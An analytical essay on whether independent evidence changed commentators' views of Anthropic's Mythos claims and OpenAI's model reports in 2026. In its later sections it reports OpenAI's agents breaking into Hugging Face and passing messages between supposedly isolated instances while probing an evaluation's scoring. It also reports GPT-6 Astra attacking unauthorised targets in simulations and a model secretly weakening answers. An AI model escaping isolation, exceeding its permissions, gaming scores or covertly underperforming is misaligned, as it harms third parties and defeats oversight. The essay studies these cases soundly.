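Disclosing who funded a trial doesn't always change how much doctors trust it. A randomised trial with general practitioners found no evidence that disclosing funding or conflicts of interest had a large effect on their confidence in a trial's conclusions. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes in the interpretation of clinical trial results*, an experiment with Dutch psychiatrists, found that disclosing industry funding had no clear effect on how credible they thought a trial was. They were more critical of trials with positive results.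 Psychiatrists who saw drug-company representatives or received industry money found the trial more credible, which may reflect either their experience of the industry or their interest in it.

The experiments with doctors are an imperfect guide to how people read AI safety reports. A drug company obviously benefits from a trial in which its drug works, so doctors know which results to suspect. Readers of a system card with alarming findings disagree about whether those findings help or hurt the company that published them, so the same distrust of industry could lead one reader to discount the findings and another to take them more seriously.

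Researchers could test this by asking people how dangerous they think a model is and how far they trust its developer. They would then randomly give them an alarming report, a reassuring one or none, and ask both questions again. If people reason like Ruth and Tom, those who expected danger should trust the developer more after the alarming report than after the reassuring one, and those who expected safety should trust it more after the reassuring one. If some people trusted the developer less after either report, bias would be the more likely cause. Another group could read the same results under an outside tester's name, to separate distrust of the company from doubts about the test.

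## Whether independent evidence has brought observers together

Two disputes in 2026 offer a rough test of whether outside evidence changes minds. In each, a developer made claims about its models, commentators publicly took sides, and people outside the company then produced their own evidence. The first was about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software flaws, and the second was about OpenAI's agents and its model GPT-6 Astra.

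### What Anthropic claimed in April

Anthropic stated in *Project Glasswing*, its announcement of 7 April 2026, that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had been in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

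Anthropic gave two main reasons for keeping the model from the public. It still had to develop safeguards that could block the most dangerous uses. It also expected other developers to build similar models soon, so the people who maintain important software needed a head start. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, with up to $100 million of free use between them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the company was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks.

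Many of the flaws were still unfixed, so describing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a hidden document. Once the document is public, anyone can recompute the code to check that Anthropic hasn't altered the text since April. But nobody can tell from a hash whether the flaw was real or serious, which is what the critics wanted to know.

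People who seemed to disagree about Mythos were often answering different questions. Readers had to decide whether the model was dangerous, whether it was much better than other companies' models, and whether Anthropic was holding it back for the reasons it gave.

### The first reactions

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, complained that Anthropic had published no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing automated tools. A *false positive* here is a warning about sound code. If 95 of a tool's 100 warnings are false, engineers may lose more time than they save by using it. Khlaaf also thought that withholding the model served Anthropic's "safety first" image while making it harder for experts to check the claims. Ajder, another commentator in the same article, found the claims "substantial" and saw no "security theatre".

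The security researcher Davi Ottenheimer searched Claude Mythos's 244-page system card for evidence that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws. In flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, he reported that the word "thousands" appeared only once, in reference to transcripts that Anthropic had reviewed. The card gave neither a count of unknown flaws nor a false-positive rate. The claim of thousands came from the announcement and a blog post, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* pointed out that it rested on only 198 manual reviews.

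Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, responded the day after the announcement. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he argued that the test had switched off a protection that real software has, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than recent models. He felt that Anthropic had played the public "to a certain degree". But in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he credited the company with "admirable restraint" and wrote that some competitors might not show it.

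The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport was more dismissive, suggesting in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that Mythos might be little more than Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, tuned to do better on a handful of benchmarks. He wanted readers to disregard almost everything AI companies claim about themselves.

Others took the announcement much as Anthropic intended. Bloomberg Government's editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) praised the company's "public-spirited" process of withholding the model, publishing a detailed card and briefing the government. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* also took the danger seriously. Its author disclosed at the top of the column that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

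The security expert Bruce Schneier doesn't fit either group. In *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, posted on 13 April, Schneier (2026) called the announcement "very much a PR play" and complained that reporters were repeating Anthropic's talking points. But he also wrote that the new models were more sophisticated attackers and that the people panicking were right about the problem, if not necessarily about its timing.

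Four days later, Schneier (2026) was kinder about the company in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay written with David Lie. They called Anthropic's decision to hold the model back "evidence of seriousness", but compared the published examples to a highlight reel, because readers couldn't tell how typical the successes were without the rate of false alarms. They also wanted Anthropic to give access to academics and to specialists in areas such as medical devices, where the software differs from the popular programs best covered in AI models' training data.

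### What Britain's tests added

AISI, the British government body that tests AI models, got early access to Mythos Preview. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, AISI's task was to find out whether Mythos was a real step forward, not to judge Anthropic's motives. AISI had been running cyber tests on AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier ones.

The most demanding test that Claude Mythos Preview passed in April was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) thought would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, of an industrial system.

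These results count against Newport's suggestion, because a model tuned to a few public benchmarks shouldn't have gained so much on a test that AISI had built itself. They are weaker evidence against Marcus. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. Whether the improvement was "incremental" also depends on whether a reader gives more weight to the six extra steps or to Mythos being the first model to finish.

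In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished the company-network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. This is weaker evidence of progress than it appears, because if the two versions were equally good and finished nine of their 20 attempts between them, chance alone would put the newer one at least three ahead nearly one time in five. The newer version also completed the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which is more informative because no model had completed it before.

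AISI also had to revise its own forecasts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both substantially exceeded that trend. Because AISI gave a number in advance, readers can measure its error, which is much harder to do when a commentator calls a model "overblown" or "terrifying".

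The discovery that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had caught up with Mythos could reasonably confirm opposite opinions of Anthropic. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, Schneier wrote in May that Anthropic's announcement had contained "an essential truth", but he noted that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable, and OpenAI was already selling that model to everyone. A sceptic can conclude that Mythos was never special, while a supporter can reply that Anthropic had predicted in April that others would soon catch up and had hurried for that reason.

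Critics also relied on the security company Aisle, which had reproduced many of Anthropic's published findings with smaller, cheaper models. A commenter on Schneier's blog objected that Aisle had told these models exactly where to look, and that they often reported flaws in code that had none. It is much easier to find a bug on a page that someone has already picked out than among millions of lines. Aisle also had a commercial interest in showing that businesses don't need the most advanced models, so readers who discount Anthropic's evidence because of its commercial interest should discount Aisle's too.

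### An answer about false alarms

On 22 May, 45 days after the announcement, Anthropic published some of the figures that Khlaaf had wanted. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported that the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Outsiders had little means of checking that total, because most of it came from partners' private software. The company gave more detail about its separate search of over 1,000 open-source projects:

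| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Mythos reported | 23,019 |
| Those that Mythos itself rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of these, the number that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Real flaws that the checkers also rated high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |

Six independent security firms did most of the checking. Fewer than one in ten of the serious warnings they examined were false, which largely answers the fear that Mythos was producing mostly false alarms. The model was less reliable about severity. According to Schneier and Lie, reviewers in April had agreed with its severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases. In the larger sample, only 69% of the real flaws that Mythos had rated high or critical kept a rating that serious. The two measures aren't identical, but the lower figure supports critics who had said 198 reviews were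 too few.

Ottenheimer was still not satisfied in a post after the update. He accepted that people had checked some of the findings but pointed out that these were only 28% of the serious ones and about 8% of the total. He called the rest of the count "dirty" because the model had graded its own work.

How much that matters depends on how the checkers chose their cases. If they chose at random, about 3,900 of the 6,202 should turn out to be serious, as Anthropic projects. If they started with the most convincing cases, and only 30% of the rest are serious, the total would be about 2,400, which is still a lot of serious flaws in software that much of the internet depends on.

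The update left other parts of Khlaaf's complaint unanswered. It gave the share of warnings that were wrong, but not how often the model flags sound code or how many flaws it misses. It included a few comparisons, such as the opinion of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, that Mythos raised fewer false alarms than human testers, but no systematic comparison with the automated tools security teams already use.

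Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supplied evidence that was harder to dismiss. Its report *The zero-days are numbered* said that the latest Firefox release fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview, compared with 22 from earlier work with Opus 4.6. The fixes suggest that Mozilla's engineers considered the flaws real. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is less reliable, because the team may have searched longer or more skilfully the second time. Mozilla judged Mythos as capable as the world's best security researchers, though it had not seen the model find any bug that an elite human couldn't have found. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, called the total "an extraordinary number" and agreed with Mozilla that the technology favoured defenders, provided they could get fixes to users quickly.

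By 22 May, software maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* on 8 June, Schneier (2026) found this "weird" and thought there was something "fishy" about the data. Anthropic had offered an explanation in its update: many reports were recent, some fixes appear without any announcement, and maintainers had so many reports to deal with that a few had asked the company to slow down. Outsiders could have tested that explanation if they had known when each maintainer received each report. Schneier's larger complaint was that Anthropic kept such details to itself and expected people to trust it.

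Schneier also wrote that the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models was "just not true". A commenter replied that Schneier couldn't know this without the data he had just accused Anthropic of withholding. The commenter was right. Schneier had good grounds to doubt that Mythos was better than GPT-5.5, but much weaker grounds to deny it.

### The June release

The argument about motives resumed on 9 June, when Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a filtered version of Mythos Preview's successor. The filters blocked dangerous requests or passed them to a weaker model. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus saw the release as proof that the alarm in April had been a sales technique. "Scare, hype, release. And repeat," he wrote. He thought Anthropic's leaders had followed this routine since GPT-2.

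The timing partly supports Marcus. Only 18 days earlier, Anthropic had written that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. By 9 June, it had concluded that breaking its cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Outsiders had little time to test that claim before the public got the model, and within days Amazon's findings about Fable 5 led to the government's restriction.

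But Anthropic had said in April that it hoped eventually to release models of this kind widely, once it had better safeguards. It had also planned to try those safeguards on a less dangerous model first. A company that meant this would have released something like Fable 5 sooner or later, and so would a company that wanted publicity, so the release is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives. The strength of the safeguards, and how long the company had tested them, would be better evidence.

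Suspicion about motives can also make people careless with facts. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* concluded that Anthropic had released a version of its withheld model "four days before filing for an IPO". But the article's own dates put the filing on 1 June, eight days before the release.

Anthropic did more damage to its reputation for openness with a different feature of Fable 5. It had made the model give weaker answers to users who asked for help building advanced AI, without telling them. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball called this "shockingly hostile" and that Anthropic quickly changed it so that users would know when the model was limiting its help. Anthropic had disclosed the practice in the system card, so people who read the card knew about it, but most customers didn't.

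The article nevertheless called it reasonable to split the model into a restricted version and a filtered public one while security teams caught up. But the filters, which were meant to prevent misuse, also made it harder for outsiders to find out what the model could do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the same newsletter, reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their questions or handed them to the weaker model. On one benchmark this happened every time.

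On 1 July, an unnamed industry figure who had used Mythos through Project Glasswing told the Washington Examiner that some of Anthropic's public statements were "exaggerated" (*Security expert*, 2026). He said Mythos was simply better at coding than the previous generation of models, and that nobody could send it to hack critical systems with a single command. His opinion is valuable because he had used the model, but it is hard to weigh because the project's members included Anthropic's competitors and readers can't tell whether he worked for one. Anthropic replied by pointing to the 10,000 vulnerabilities.

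In October, Anthropic opened its advanced cyber models to a wider range of security professionals through a scheme with three levels of access. This partly met the request Schneier and Lie had made in April, though they had also wanted funded access for academics.

### Who moved, and about what

The table compares the critics' earlier and later statements. Schneier and Marcus are the most useful cases because they commented both before and after most of the evidence arrived.

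| Observer | On the model's abilities | On Anthropic's motives and openness |
|---|---|---|
| Schneier | **April:** a real advance in cyberattack skills. **June:** finds many flaws, but no better than other models | **April:** a PR play, but also evidence of seriousness. **June:** a "fantastic PR move"; "trust us" is a big problem |
| Marcus | **April:** incrementally better, and no immediate threat. **June:** the world has not ended | **April:** the public was played "to a certain degree". **Before the release:** "admirable restraint". **June:** a routine of scaring people, then releasing |
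| Ottenheimer | **April:** no count of flaws and no error rate. **After May:** some findings confirmed, most still unchecked | **April:** verification was destroying trust in Anthropic. **After May:** still accused it of blurring the model's estimates with confirmed flaws |
| Khlaaf | **April:** experts cannot validate the claims | **After the February policy change:** a "veneer of safety". **April:** secrecy serves the company's image |

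Khlaaf made her comment about the "veneer", which the AI Now Institute also relayed, when Anthropic weakened its safety policy. Both of her statements came before the May figures, so they can't show whether those figures changed her mind. The same is true of Ajder and of Bloomberg's editors, who reached their favourable verdicts in April.

The evidence narrowed the dispute about abilities. Mozilla's fixes and the reviewers' checks made it hard to maintain that most of the flaws Mythos found were imaginary. Ottenheimer and Schneier argued instead about how many were serious, how many the maintainers had fixed and whether rival models could do as well. Schneier came to see Mythos's advantage over other models as smaller, even as he acknowledged how much it was finding. Asking only whether he had become more or less impressed would miss this distinction.

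Neither Schneier nor Marcus ended up with a more favourable view of Anthropic's motives than he had held in the spring. Both men's June posts lacked the praise found in their earlier ones. This is roughly what one should expect, because AISI's results would have been the same whether Anthropic had restricted Mythos to protect the public, to attract customers or for both reasons.

The tests should have affected beliefs about Anthropic's honesty. Suppose an honest company's striking claims survive outside testing 90% of the time, and a boastful company's survive 50% of the time. A reader who thought Anthropic equally likely to be either should become 64% confident that it is honest after one claim survives. Critics who acknowledged the discoveries but gave Anthropic no credit for reporting them accurately updated too little, while supporters who treated the discoveries as proof of good intentions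 updated too much.

Altman's position is hard to interpret. In the same month that he accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", OpenAI announced that it would withhold its own cyber model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, from the general public. If OpenAI thought its model was dangerous, it had less reason to mock Anthropic's caution. Schneier suspected that OpenAI wanted some of the attention. If so, OpenAI probably thought Anthropic's publicity was working.

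### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

The second case began with a real incident rather than a staged demonstration. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and METR published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour the same day. The accounts left little room for argument about the scale of the incident, in which about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. METR found that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It also concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. This explanation was less obvious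 than cheating, and readers had more reason to believe it from METR than from OpenAI, whose agents had done the damage.

OpenAI's admission is weaker evidence of candour than it would have been if nobody else had known about the attack. Suppose a candid company would admit responsibility 95% of the time. A less candid one might admit it 70% of the time once the victim had gone public, because an investigation could expose it anyway. A reader who was 50% confident that OpenAI was candid would be only 58% confident after the admission. If the attack had been secret, and a less candid company would have admitted it only 10% of the time, the same admission would have raised the reader's confidence to 90%.

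People who agreed about what the agents did could also draw different lessons from it. Apollo took the incident as a reason to put evaluators inside companies. Others could see a company that had lost control of its systems, which reflects on OpenAI's competence, or one that had let METR examine its failure, which reflects on its openness. Mowshowitz's posts that autumn similarly criticised the companies' safety culture but gave OpenAI credit for candour.

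### Two results for GPT-6 Astra

In September, OpenAI's claims about GPT-6 Astra seemed to conflict with a government test. The company reported that misaligned outcomes had fallen from 18.8% to 3.4%. AISI reported its own results on 28 September. According to The Next Web, an early version of Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets it had no permission to touch in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

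Both results can be accurate. One possible reason is that the average rate of misbehaviour across many situations can be low even if the rate in a few is high. If one in every hundred of OpenAI's test situations had resembled AISI's, Astra could have misbehaved in 29.2% of those and about 3.1% of the others, and the overall rate would still have been 3.4%.

Another is that AISI counted completed attacks, and a model needs ability as well as willingness to complete one. The following figures are invented, apart from the last column:

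| Model | Runs in which it tries to attack | Attempts that succeed | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 15% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.5% | 80% | 29.2% |

In this example, Astra is less inclined to misbehave than Sol but completes more than four times as many attacks because it is much better at them. OpenAI could report better alignment while AISI reported more danger, and both reports would be true.

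AISI had also switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block harmful cyber activity. Its result is therefore a poor guide to what ordinary customers would see, but it helps show what the model might do if those filters failed or weren't in use. This still matters because companies often run models internally under different safeguards from the public version.

News coverage did little to help readers combine the two results. The Next Web's headline was about the simulated attacks. Someone who saw only that headline could easily conclude that OpenAI's figure was false, while someone who saw only OpenAI's figure could conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

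OpenAI and AISI could narrow the disagreement by running each other's tests on both models. If Astra did better than Sol on OpenAI's test and worse on AISI's no matter who ran them, the difference would come from the tests themselves. If the results depended on who ran the tests, readers would have reason to suspect the testers' methods or honesty.

### The people who never posted again

Public statements are a selected sample of what people believe, because commentators choose when to write. Someone who has called claims about a model overblown has little incentive to publish a correction. Suppose 100 sceptics comment on an announcement and 60 of them later change their minds. If 10% of those who changed their minds write again, and 40% of those who didn't, readers will see 6 sceptics who changed their minds and 16 who restated their views. They will think about a quarter of the sceptics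 changed their minds, rather than 60%.

The selection can also work the other way, since a famous critic's change of mind makes a better story than a repeated complaint. Employees, contractors and business partners may keep quiet for fear of losing work. Schneier's five posts in eight weeks are an unusually informative record of his own views, but a handful of well-known writers can't represent the officials, customers and engineers who read the same evidence and acted on it without commenting publicly.

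Opinion polls avoid part of this problem because they reach people who would never have written a post. Morning Consult and the Bentley-Gallup survey (2026) track public trust over time, but they measure attitudes to AI in general, so a fall in trust after August might reflect the attack on Hugging Face or worries about jobs, schools or fake videos. Most Americans in Verasight's June survey did not know enough about Anthropic's dispute with the government to say which side they trusted more on safety, so few are likely to have weighed AISI's results against Anthropic's claims.

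The average can also stay steady while individual people change their minds. If 30% of people trust AI companies in January and 30% do in December, nobody may have changed their mind, or a tenth of the public may have gained trust while another tenth lost it. Distinguishing these cases would require surveying the same people both times, with questions that name the company and the report.
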